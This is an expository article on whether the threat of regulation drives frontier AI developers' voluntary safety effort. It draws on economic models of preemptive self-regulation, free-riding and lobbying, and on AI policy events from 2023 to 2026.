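# The threat of regulation as a driver of voluntary AI safety effort

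## Voluntary safety effort and the threat of regulation

The threat of regulation is the prospect that a government will impose binding rules on an industry that has few or none. Economists and political scientists have long considered it one reason firms restrain themselves, since a company that improves its conduct early may persuade legislators that they need no law, or only a mild one. *Preempting future regulations* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) models self-regulation as a way to keep new rules from passing. The chapter opens with quotations, including one from a 1975 work in which Herbert Phillips, technical director of the American association of home appliance makers, says that "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government."

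The same reasoning may apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 several of them have published safety policies, tested models for dangerous abilities before release and in at least one case withheld a model from the public, often without being legally required to. If they take these measures because they fear regulation, and stop when the fear passes, then a government that drops its plans for a law also removes a reason for the restraint that made the law seem unnecessary. This doubt dates back to the first pledges that developers made to the White House, in July 2023. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis of those pledges by the AI governance research centre GovAI, left open whether they would turn out to be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation".

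### What counts as voluntary safety effort

Voluntary safety effort is action a firm takes to reduce the risks of advanced AI, at some sacrifice to itself, when no current law requires it. The sacrifice may be money, staff, computing time or sales lost to delay. A statement of principles does not count if it changes nothing about how the company trains, tests or sells its models.

The best-known kind of voluntary safety effort is the safety framework, a published policy in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. A company might commit to testing every new model for the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and to holding back any model that has this ability until its safeguards work. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, dates the first such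 policies to September 2023.

A framework calls for testing before release, which a developer can do alone or let outsiders take part in. In 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, evaluate their models before public release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign rules for frontier AI by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes these agreements.

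Developers usually report the results in a system card, a document published around a model's release that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Some developers call it a model card. A typical entry would give the model's score on a test of hacking skill and the restrictions the company added because of that score. Writing the card costs little compared with the testing, but publishing it gives rivals, journalists and regulators information the company could have kept private.

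Securing model weights is a less visible kind of safety effort. Weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output, so a thief who copies them has the model and can remove its safeguards. To protect them, a company can reduce the number of employees with access to the files and pay for systems that enforce the limit. Safety research is another kind of effort. A team that studies a model's internal workings to learn why it gives the answers it does may produce nothing the company can sell.

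Delaying a release is the most plainly costly form of voluntary safety effort. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from the public and gave access only to a limited set of vetted organisations. The model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself across the major operating systems. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled Anthropic's decision, and that another company might have decided differently.

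### Promises and deeds

Much of what developers announce consists of promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) describes eight commitments that fifteen companies made starting in July 2023, covering product safety, system security and public trust. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, later twenty, made stronger written promises. They committed to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

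*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories had not published the framework they promised, including all three of the Chinese signatories it names. Testing is harder to check than publication. CSIS cites the 2025 AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI. In the index, only three of seven firms reported substantive tests for capabilities linked to dangers such as bioterrorism, though firms may have tested more than they disclosed.

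Writing and publishing a safety framework is an action, but what the framework says the company will do with a dangerous model remains a promise until such a model exists. Some promises have deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House said on 3 December 2026 that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire external auditors of model safety by the end of that month and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Outsiders can hold the companies to these commitments once the deadlines arrive.

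Whether safety effort fades with the threat of regulation depends mostly on how easily a firm can reverse it. A firm can easily rewrite or withdraw a revocable pledge, and most published commitments are of this kind. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that the laboratories define what safety means, judge whether they meet their own standards, and revise the commitments unilaterally. Sunk effort, such as money already spent on securing model weights, cannot be undone whatever happens in Congress, although the company can still refuse to spend more next year. If fear of regulation was what restrained a developer, a weaker threat would probably show first in the wording of its pledges and only later, if at all, in its security systems.

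### Where voluntary conduct ends

Once a law requires a safety measure, a firm that takes it is complying, and its conduct no longer shows what it would have done on its own. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) now requires developers to publish a safety framework if they train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn at least $500 million a year. A smaller developer that publishes one is still acting voluntarily under California law. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would extend this requirement nationwide. Large developers would have to write, publish and follow a framework and undergo an independent audit every year (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

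The European Union's AI Act is a more complicated case. It requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report incidents and keep the models secure. A separate code of practice, which developers may choose to sign, explains how to meet these requirements. Signing is voluntary, but the Act already requires much of what signatories then do. Only what the code requires beyond the Act is voluntary, and the companies and the code's defenders disagree about how much that is. CSIS notes that the code requires evaluation by outside experts, with exceptions, while the Act does not.

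Anthropic voluntarily held back Mythos in April 2026. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to suspend access to its newest models, as Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) recount in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. The second restriction is not evidence of voluntary effort, although it looks much like the first from outside. In the same period, the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. A company that gives in to such pressure still acts without a legal duty, so its restraint counts as voluntary even though it responds to a very direct threat.

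Merely counting safety measures can mislead in two ways. The number of published frameworks can rise after a law passes even if voluntary effort has not increased. Voluntary effort can also shrink because the law now requires what developers used to do by choice, which is the opposite of backsliding. The months between a law's signing and its start date need particular care. A developer that complies during that period is acting before it has to, but it is preparing for a rule and no longer trying to prevent one.

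### The parts of a regulatory threat

Regulatory threat is the cost a firm can expect from binding rules that may be adopted and enforced. A rough estimate multiplies the probability that a law passes, the probability that it is enforced, and its strictness, measured by the cost of compliance. For example, if a hypothetical bill had a 50% chance of passing, a 50% chance of being enforced if passed, and a compliance cost of $100 million for a developer, the expected cost would be $25 million, and halving any of the three figures would halve it.

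Each part can change on its own. In Utah, a White House letter lowered the probability that a bill would become law without changing the duties it proposed. The bill, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

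The strictness of SB 53 changed as the bill moved through the California legislature. Lawmakers added a requirement to retain an outside evaluator in July 2025, then removed it before the final vote. The bill stayed under consideration throughout, but the cost it would impose on developers rose and then fell.

The clearest example for enforcement is Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, in which President Trump told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers the objections of Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center and argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Even if he is right and the statutes remain unchanged, a state may find its law harder to apply if it expects the Justice Department to challenge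 it in court.

In practice, legislators trade a bill's strictness against its chance of passing. SB 1047, a California bill that included a requirement to be able to shut a model down, drew heavy industry opposition and was vetoed in September 2024. The milder SB 53 became law a year later. CSIS finds the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills fail and modest ones pass. A milder bill may therefore be the greater threat, because it is more likely to pass.

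The number of bills is also a poor gauge of the threat of regulation, because it includes bills on AI of every sort. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an industry count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, discusses only three states that have enacted oversight of frontier models: California, New York and Illinois.

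### Two meanings of "preemption"

Economists and lawyers use the word "preemption" to mean different things in this debate. In economics, a firm preempts a rule by acting before the government does. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019) use the word this way in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, where they argue that companies can adopt modest restraints of their own to forestall stricter public ones. The unambiguous term is "preemptive self-regulation", which means voluntary effort to prevent, delay or soften binding rules.

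In American law, "preemption" means that the law of a higher government displaces that of a lower one. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports a remark by Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective". He was talking about Congress and the states, not the kind of strategy the appliance makers used. A plainer term for preemption in his sense is "federal override of state law".

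Such an override can take several forms, with different effects on the threat. A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate struck from a budget bill in July 2025, would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but would create federal duties in the same areas. In November 2026 Representative Trahan, one of its two lead authors, proposed a "floor" instead, under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Lawyers call both the moratorium and the floor "preemption", but a developer could welcome the moratorium and still fear the floor because it would add federal rules on top of state ones.

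### The course of the threat, 2023 to 2026

The threat of regulation began to rise in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 made the safety of advanced models a federal concern. It last changed with the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

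| Period | Course of the threat | Main dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | Rising | Executive Order 14110 (2023); EU AI Act enacted (June 2024); veto of SB 1047 interrupts the rise (September 2024) | CSIS |
| 2025 | Federal retreat | AI Action Plan against "onerous" regulation (July); Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws (December) | CSIS |
| 2025–2026 | EU and state rules persisting | EU AI Act remains law; Senate rejects the moratorium 99 to 1 (July 2025); California (September 2025), New York (December 2025) and Illinois (2026) enact frontier laws | CSIS; Broadband Breakfast; AEI |
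| 2026 | Federal threat returning | Export-control directive (June); FRONTIER Act introduced (July); Democrats win both chambers (November) | CSIS; Broadband Breakfast; Lau and colleagues |

The second and third phases overlap, which complicates any test of the theory. Washington's retreat in 2025 reduced the federal threat, but a developer with customers in Paris and offices in San Francisco still faced the prospect of binding rules because other governments went on legislating. The federal threat has only partly returned. Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Representative Jay Obernolte, who has not signed on to her changes, according to Lau and colleagues. The new majorities also fall short of the two thirds in each chamber needed to override a presidential veto.

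## How a threat can make an industry act before any law exists

Economists developed much of the theory of preemptive self-regulation by studying pollution, where governments often settle for a voluntary agreement with polluters instead of passing a law. The simplest version treats the industry as one actor, so it leaves out each firm's temptation to let its rivals bear the cost.

### Bargaining with a regulator

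*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models the bargain between a regulator and a polluting firm when a legislature may step in if they fail to agree. A weaker threat of legislation leads to a weaker agreement, even if the regulator's goals stay the same. Suppose a law would cost the firm $80 million and has a 60% chance of passing if there is no agreement. Refusing to agree then costs the firm $48 million on average, so it should accept any agreement that costs less. If the chance of a law drops to 20%, the firm should accept a cost of at most $16 million.

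The regulator has reasons to settle too. An agreement can let the firm find the cheapest way to cut pollution, and it can save administrative costs. Segerson and Miceli found that, with a single firm, there always exists some agreement that benefits both sides. The firm generally cuts more pollution under the agreement when legislation is more likely. If legislation is likely enough, the cut can reach the level that is best for society, but this isn't guaranteed.

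In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Segerson and Miceli (1998) asked whether such agreements are "good or bad news for environmental protection". If some agreement is always possible, a firm's signature alone doesn't settle the question, because a regulator that poses almost no threat can still get a firm to sign on undemanding terms.

A voluntary agreement may be a sign that the threat of regulation has failed. Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, studied programmes in which a government offers modest technical help and good publicity to firms that reach environmental goals. Earlier papers had treated these programmes as a cheap and superior way to avoid clumsy regulation. In Lyon and Maxwell's more general model, they may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has made an environmental tax impossible.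 Segerson (2013), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection and Resource Management*, reviewed the economic literature and concluded that voluntary approaches can work in some contexts if governments design them carefully, but otherwise probably will not.

### When advocates have to pay for a campaign

The bargaining model takes the threat of a law as given. In practice, someone has to spend time and money organising support for a bill. Lyon and Maxwell (2004) centre their model on that cost in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, and find a less straightforward link between threat and effort.

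The model's three players are an industry, an advocacy group that wants less pollution, and a regulator. The industry moves first and chooses an amount of voluntary effort, V, which it cannot later undo. The group sees V and decides whether to campaign for a law, and campaigning costs it k. If the group campaigns, the regulator proposes a law, which passes with probability p. Otherwise, the regulator proposes nothing.

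Effort V costs the industry V², so each further step is more expensive than the last. The benefit to the advocates equals the level of effort, so effort of 0.3 is worth 0.3 to them. A regulator who weighs this benefit against the industry's cost would set the legal requirement at the level z that maximizes z − z². That level is 1/2, which would cost the industry 1/4.

The advocates' decision comes down to what a campaign could add. If they win, effort rises from V to 1/2. If they lose, it stays at V. The campaign is therefore worth p(1/2 − V) to them on average, and they stay out if this is no more than k. The smallest effort that keeps them out is

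V = 1/2 − k/p.

The industry will choose either this amount of effort or none. Less effort would not stop the campaign, so the industry would bear the cost of that effort and still face the proposed law. More would be wasted, because the advocates would already have given up. Deterring the campaign costs V², while doing nothing costs p/4 on average, the cost of the law times its chance of passing. The industry therefore chooses to deter the campaign when V² is below p/4.

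The table applies these formulas to a campaign cost of k = 0.05. The figures are illustrative and do not come from Lyon and Maxwell's paper.

| Chance that a bill passes (p) | Effort that would deter a campaign (V) | Cost of that effort (V²) | Expected cost of doing nothing | Effort the industry chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0 (no campaign) | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.028 | 0.038 | 0.17 |
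| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.184 | 0.175 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.198 | 0.225 | 0.44 |

When p is at most 0.10, the industry need not do anything. Even if it makes no effort, the advocates have at most a one-in-ten chance of gaining 1/2, so their expected gain is no more than the 0.05 they would spend.

Between 0.10 and about 0.17, a campaign is barely worthwhile for the advocates, so a little voluntary effort by the industry is enough to deter them. The industry makes that effort even though the bill would probably have failed anyway.

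From about 0.17 to about 0.75, the industry does nothing and accepts the risk that the law will pass. In this range, the advocates' prospects are good enough that only a large effort would keep them out, but the law is still too uncertain to justify that effort.

Voluntary effort becomes worthwhile again when the bill's chance of passing is above about 0.75, but for a different reason. The industry will very probably have to meet the legal standard if it waits, so it does better to act first and do slightly less than the law would demand. If the bill were certain to pass, effort of 0.45 would be enough. The advocates would accept the 0.05 shortfall from the legal standard because it equals what a campaign would cost them. In effect, as Lyon and Maxwell observe, the industry gains most of what the advocates would have spent on politics.

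### Why the middle range is empty

The model's surprising gap in the middle arises because the advocates cannot commit to not campaigning after the industry acts. At p = 0.5, both sides would gain from a binding deal in which the industry made an effort of 0.30. The industry would pay 0.09 instead of an expected 0.125, and the advocates would get 0.30 instead of the 0.20 they could expect from campaigning against an industry that had done nothing. But without a binding deal, the advocates can campaign for the rest once the industry has spent the money. An even chance of another 0.20 is worth 0.10 to them, twice the cost of the campaign. The industry can foresee this, so it does nothing.

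A regulator who could commit to the deal would close the gap. At p = 0.5, the industry would accept an agreement of up to about 0.35; above that, it would rather risk the law. This is why effort falls steadily as the threat weakens in the bargaining model, while the campaign model has a break in that relation. How an industry responds to a moderate threat may depend on whether anyone can credibly promise that no law will follow if it behaves well.

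### A falling threat can raise effort

With a campaign cost of 0.05, a fall in p from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces effort from 0.44 to zero. This matches the familiar prediction that industry restrains itself less as regulation becomes less likely. But a further fall in p to 0.15 raises effort to 0.17, and when p is below 0.10, effort is zero again. Lyon and Maxwell's general proposition is that a greater probability of regulation may lead to either more or less voluntary effort. They present it as a challenge to the prevailing view that only a strong threat leads industry to take significant action, and they quote a 2002 survey by Alberini and Segerson and a 2003 OECD report as examples of that view.

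In this example, the effort that returns under a weak threat never exceeds about 0.21, roughly two fifths of what the law would require, whereas an industry that acts under a strong threat makes an effort of at least 0.43. The amount of effort therefore matters as much as its direction, because an industry that makes a token effort under a remote threat and one that comes close to the legal standard under an imminent threat are both preempting regulation.

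Lyon and Maxwell also suggest that if the chance of a law rises steadily as the public grows concerned, companies may act early, pause, then act again shortly before the law would pass. They add that the same reasoning might explain why voluntary effort differs between states at the same time, since an issue can be further along in one state than in another.

Raising the cost of a campaign, k, weakens the threat, but it can either lower or raise the industry's effort. Where the industry is already acting, it can do less and still deter a campaign. At p = 0.9, raising k from 0.05 to 0.08 lowers effort from 0.44 to 0.41. At p = 0.5, the same change raises effort from zero to 0.34, because deterring the advocates now takes little enough effort to be worthwhile. Once k passes about 0.074, the middle range of p in which the industry makes no effort disappears, and the industry deters every campaign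 that would otherwise happen.

Two of the model's assumptions are reasons not to take these numbers too literally. The first is that the law always requires 1/2, so the industry cannot get a milder bill through partial effort. Legislators do soften bills, as California's did with SB 53, and an industry that hoped for softer terms would have some reason to act even in the middle range. The second is that the probability of passage is fixed, though Lyon and Maxwell got similar results in an earlier version where lobbying by both sides determined it.

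The assumption that effort is sunk matters more for frontier developers. Money already spent on securing model weights fits it well, but a revocable pledge does not. If advocates expect a developer to drop its pledge once they stop campaigning, the pledge gives them no reason to stop. Strictly applied, the model implies that a revocable pledge cannot deter a campaign unless something else, such as the embarrassment of breaking one's word, discourages the developer from withdrawing it.

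### When the industry cannot tell whether a campaign is coming

So far the industry has known exactly what a campaign would cost its opponents. Lyon and Maxwell also studied the more realistic case in which the industry has to guess. In their simulations, the cost could be its average, K, or 0.05 above or below K. They made the two extreme values more likely while keeping the average the same, and calculated the industry's best response each time. A proposed bill always had a 90% chance of passing.

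When campaigns were fairly expensive on average (K = 0.17), uncertainty about their cost raised the industry's effort. The industry chose effort of 0.32 when it was almost sure of the cost and 0.37 when the three possible costs were about equally likely. In the second case, there was a one-in-three chance that a campaign would cost the advocates only 0.12, and the industry found the extra effort to deter them worthwhile even at that cost.

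When campaigns were cheap on average (K = 0.05), uncertainty about their cost had the opposite effect. When the industry was nearly certain of the cost, its effort was 0.45, which matches the formula's exact answer of 0.444 rounded up to the next hundredth. When the three possible costs were about equally likely, effort fell to 0.39. The lowest possible cost was now zero, and advocates who can campaign for free will do so unless the industry already meets the full legal standard. The industry stopped trying to deter advocates with zero or average costs and did only enough to deter those with the highest cost.

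Lyon and Maxwell give a condition under which the industry will do enough to rule out a campaign altogether. If α is the probability that the cost takes its average value and ε is the distance of the extremes from that average, it is sufficient that

ε/K < p(1 − α)/2.

The condition requires that the possible costs be close together, that the bill be likely to pass, and that there be a real chance the advocates' costs are low. It is only just met in the simulation with expensive campaigns and the most uncertainty, where the left side is 0.294 and the right side is 0.302.

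Lyon and Maxwell infer that an advocacy group nobody expects to act should keep others uncertain about its plans, while one that is likely to act should make itself predictable. By this reasoning, a large organisation with too many causes to campaign on them all would do best to claim that it cares about all of them equally.

Their real-world example is American climate policy in 2004. The George W. Bush administration had rejected both the Kyoto Protocol, the international climate treaty, and mandatory limits on emissions, yet a growing number of US companies were cutting their greenhouse gases. In the Chicago Climate Exchange, 28 large companies had committed to cut emissions by 4% from their 1998–2001 levels by 2006. Frontier AI developers were in a comparable position in 2025, when the US administration opposed new rules but developers continued some of their safety efforts.

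The example is at best suggestive evidence for the model. Lyon and Maxwell did not measure how likely the companies thought a law was. Their simulations also assume that a campaign may not start but that, if it does, a bill is almost certain to pass. It is hard to see how a federal climate bill could have been that likely to pass under a hostile president. The companies may have been anticipating the next administration. Or the threat may have been just strong enough to make a small effort worthwhile, which would fit a target as modest as 4%. Lyon and Maxwell acknowledge that firms have other reasons for voluntary action, such as raising their rivals' costs, but they left these out of the model to isolate the effect of the threat.

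Advocates can also put pressure on a company directly. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, by Egorov and Harstad, models activists who can boycott a firm. Without a regulator, being able to self-regulate hurts the firm, because activists will keep up a costly boycott hoping to force it to change. When there is a regulator, this option helps the firm. The firm self-regulates to prevent public rules, and the activists boycott to make such rules more likely.

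### Does voluntary effort reduce the demand for rules?

In all of these models, preemption works only if people who would otherwise press for a law lose interest when companies act on their own. If they don't, an industry pays to restrain itself and still gets the law. Malhotra and colleagues tested this premise in survey experiments on six environmental issues. They surveyed three groups that demand environmental regulation: voters, government officials, and activists, whom they reached with help from the conservation organisation Audubon. Dana and Nadler write in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* that scholars had generally not asked whether private restraint changes what the electorate wants, and that this study was a notable exception.

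Malhotra (2019) summarises the design for general readers. The researchers first asked people how strongly they supported a strict rule, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then described a voluntary programme and asked again. The programmes varied in depth (companies would make their plastic containers from either 70% or 30% recycled material) and in breadth (either all or half of the companies in the industry would take part).

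Modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict rules, and the effect was strongest when every company joined. The researchers also simulated the political contest between supporters and opponents of regulation. Without any voluntary effort, the supporters prevailed in 68% of cases. When the whole industry adopted the modest standard, they prevailed in 16%, and when it adopted the demanding one, in 4%. The modest standard therefore reduced their success rate by 52 percentage points, compared with 64 for the demanding one. A further combination, evidently a demanding standard that only half the companies adopted, lowered their success rate only slightly.

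These results support the premise of the models but not their measure of effort. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, advocates care only about the industry's total effort. If companies are of equal size and those outside the programme use no recycled material, the industry average is 35% when half the companies use 70% recycled material, and 30% when all of them use 30%. The advocates in the model would therefore prefer the narrow programme, but people in the experiments were much more willing to give up on regulation when the programme was broad. Malhotra suggests that a programme covering every company may look like a true substitute for a law, and concludes that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective".

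The percentages are shares of simulated contests, not of respondents who changed their minds or of bills that failed. The researchers also asked the same people the same question before and after describing the programme, so some may have changed their answers because they thought a change was expected. And respondents gave up nothing by answering, unlike an official who drops a bill or an activist who ends a campaign. The experiments show that voluntary effort can weaken support for rules, as the theory requires, but not how often it has stopped a law.

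Voluntary safety effort could sometimes even strengthen the case for a law. When a developer tests its models thoroughly before release, it is harder for the industry to claim that a legal duty to test would be ruinous. Legislators can also copy a developer's safety framework into a bill.

If the finding about breadth holds for AI, a developer gains little political protection by being careful alone. The Seoul signatories that failed to publish a safety framework would then have weakened the case that the other signatories could make against regulation.

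## What changes when the firms are rivals, and how to test the theory

A law on frontier AI would apply to every large developer. If voluntary effort averts it, all of them benefit, including those that did nothing, so each would rather its rivals made the effort. Economists call this free-riding. It weakens the threat's effect on voluntary effort, because the companies may all want to avoid a law while no single company finds it worthwhile to act.

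### Why some effort survives free-riding

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1999) models firms that restrain themselves so that consumers will not find it worth organising to push for a law. According to *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003), free-riding in that model means that every firm invests too little, but none leaves the whole burden to the others.

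*Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) shows how the shortfall grows with the number of firms. In the model, a regulator sees what the firms have done and then decides how hard to push for a law. The more the firms have done, the less a law would add, so the regulator pushes less hard and a law is less likely to pass. Each firm bears the full cost of its own effort, but its rivals also benefit from the lower risk of a law.

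An invented example shows roughly how large the problem is. Suppose a law would require effort of 1 from every firm, and effort r costs a firm r². The law has an 80% chance of passing if no firm acts, and that chance falls in proportion to the industry's average effort. A firm alone in its industry would choose effort of 0.50, which cuts the chance of a law to 40%. Two firms deciding separately would choose 0.36 each. Five would choose 0.21 each, leaving a 63% chance of a law. Effort never falls to zero, because a very small amount costs almost nothing and still lowers the risk slightly.

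If the five firms could commit to a joint decision, each would go back to an effort of 0.50, and its expected cost would fall from 0.65 to 0.55. Coordination therefore raises effort when the only alternative is a law. But Fleckinger and Glachant find that it can do harm when a regulator with strong bargaining power plans to negotiate an agreement that every firm must join. The least active firm then sets the terms, because it loses least if the talks fail. Firms that coordinated beforehand could have one firm do nothing in order to get a weaker agreement for all of them.

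Dawson and Segerson study a different case, in which a regulator sets a target for the whole industry and will tax every firm if the industry misses it. In their example, two identical firms each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100, and the regulator wants total emissions cut from 20 units to 16. If both firms cut by 2, each earns $96. If only one takes part, it has to cut by 4 and earns $84, while the other still earns $100. If neither takes part, each pays the tax and is left with $64.

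In the stable outcome, one firm does all the work. It would prefer to change places with its rival, but if it stopped, the industry would miss the target and its own profit would drop from $84 to $64. In the general model, with any number of identical firms, the only stable agreement is the smallest one that is still worthwhile for its members. Any larger group would lose members who could leave without ending the agreement.

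A harder target makes this less secure. When the regulator in the example wants emissions of 12 units, a firm acting alone earns $36, the same as it would under the tax, so an outcome in which nobody takes part is also stable. Dawson and Segerson expect firms to avoid that outcome because it leaves some worse off and none better off, but each firm would have to trust that others will act.

Frontier AI has few large developers, so any one of them is more likely to be pivotal than a firm in an industry of hundreds. The model has a fixed target, but no government has announced how much AI safety effort would be enough to avert a law. A small group of careful developers also might not satisfy the public, since the narrow programmes in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments did little to reduce support for rules.

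### Lobbying can take the place of effort

A company can also persuade legislators to weaken or drop a proposed law. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) models a polluter that can either reach an agreement with a regulator or face a legislature that it lobbies with campaign contributions. Legislators care about both public welfare and the contributions, so any law they pass is milder than the regulator would like.

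Lobbying makes the law cheaper to comply with, but lobbying also costs money. Suppose effort B is worth B to the public and costs the firm B²/2, so the best level for society is 1. If legislators give public welfare a weight of 0.6 and contributions a weight of 0.4, Glachant's formulas give a law that requires effort of 0.6. The firm would spend 0.18 on complying and another 0.12 on contributions, so it would accept any agreement that costs less than 0.30, which means effort of up to 0.77. An agreement can be stricter than the law it replaces because the firm saves what it would have spent on lobbying.

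That result depends on the firm keeping its word, and Glachant notes that almost no voluntary agreement is legally binding. If the firm breaks one, the regulator can only go back to the legislature, and the punishment comes later. The firm complies only if

cost of the agreed effort ≤ δ × (cost of the law + cost of lobbying),

where δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the firm gives to costs in the next period. At δ = 0.9, it will keep an agreement that asks for effort of up to 0.73, which is still more than the law would require. At δ = 0.5 the limit is 0.55, which is less. An impatient firm will nonetheless sign almost anything, because signing postpones the law. Glachant calls this a "delaying" strategy.

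Glachant (2007) later found, in *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, that such agreements can be better for society than legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither side discounts the future heavily. It is doubtful that frontier developers meet the second condition, because a company that expects the next two years to decide who leads the market may care little about a law that would arrive in the third year.

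In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the firm and the regulator both lobby the legislature, and the chance of a law equals the regulator's share of their total spending. Voluntary effort still makes a law less likely because it reduces what the regulator would gain from one. It also reduces what a law would cost the firm, which can lead the firm to lobby less. But if the two sides are going to negotiate an agreement, the firm makes an effort beforehand only when doing so will weaken the regulator's position, and the final agreement then requires less than it otherwise would have.

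Lobbying also complicates any test of the theory. If developers persuade a government to drop a bill and then relax their safety policies, the threat and the effort fall together, as the theory predicts. But the developers helped reduce the threat, and they may have lobbied because they already wanted to relax those policies.

### What effort reveals about a firm's costs

Regulators usually know less than a company does about its safety costs, but they can infer something from its voluntary effort. In *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, Maxwell considers a firm that could comply with new rules cheaply. Substantial effort would do more to prevent regulation, but it might also reveal the firm's low costs and make it a target for strict enforcement if a law passed anyway. By doing as little as the rest of the industry, the firm keeps its chance of flexible treatment. Similarly, an AI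 developer that ran months of outside tests and still released its model on time would have trouble arguing later that a legal duty to test was unworkable.

A firm that would find the rules expensive to follow may have the opposite incentive. It gains the most from lenient treatment, so it may restrain itself early to show good faith and ask for leniency later. Once the law is in place and the firm has that leniency, its performance may get worse.

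These arguments make it risky to infer a firm's character from its conduct. The developer that does the most voluntary safety work may be the one that most fears strict rules, and a developer that does little may be hiding how easily it could do more.

### A race in which developers can pledge to be safe

The models so far come from environmental policy, where a firm that cuts pollution loses money but rarely loses its market. In AI, safety work also takes time, and a slower developer may lose to a faster one. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) centres its model on this trade-off between safety and speed.

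In one model of rivalry, two developers race for a prize. Taking safety precautions lowers a developer's payoff in every round and limits its speed to 1. A developer that skips them avoids that loss and moves faster, at speed 1.5 in the main examples, but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. When the prize is large and the race is short, the outcome depends mostly on the probability of disaster. At a speed of 1.5, developers choose safety on their own if that probability is above about 78%. Below about 33%, their combined payoff is higher if both skip precautions. Between these values, both would be better off if both took precautions, but each has an incentive to skip them.

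Han and colleagues then let the developers pledge to be safe. A pledge takes effect only if both developers make it. If one breaks its pledge, either its rival or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A rival that punishes also loses some speed itself. A developer that never pledged is not punished. Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers, who tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

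In the middle range of risk, where developers are tempted to race, pledges reduced unsafe conduct more than punishment without pledges did, for most strengths of punishment. Much of this reduction came from developers who acted safely only with a partner who had also pledged and raced against everyone else, so refusing to pledge gave no head start. When the risk was low, pledges left developers free to skip precautions, whereas punishing all unsafe conduct suppressed risk-taking that was beneficial in the model. When punishing a rival greatly hurt the punisher and had little effect on the rival, some developers pledged and then cheated.

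The benefits are easy to overstate. The model counts a disaster as a loss to the developer that caused it but leaves out harm to anyone else, so a 30% risk can appear worth taking. Each race has only two developers, although Han and colleagues expect similar results with more. The model also has no law that follows if both developers refuse to pledge, so it cannot show how they respond to a threat of regulation. Its results suggest that a pledge needs a penalty for breaking it, and that a developer may keep its pledge only while its rivals keep theirs.

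### Why effort would fall when the threat does

Most of these models do not predict that developers will do less when the threat of a law fades, even though that prediction seems obvious. In Lyon and Maxwell's campaign model the industry cannot take its effort back, and Fleckinger and Glachant treat self-regulation as a perfect commitment, so the effort stays even if the threat disappears after the firm has acted. These models compare an industry under a strong threat with one under a weak threat, rather than following one industry as the threat recedes.

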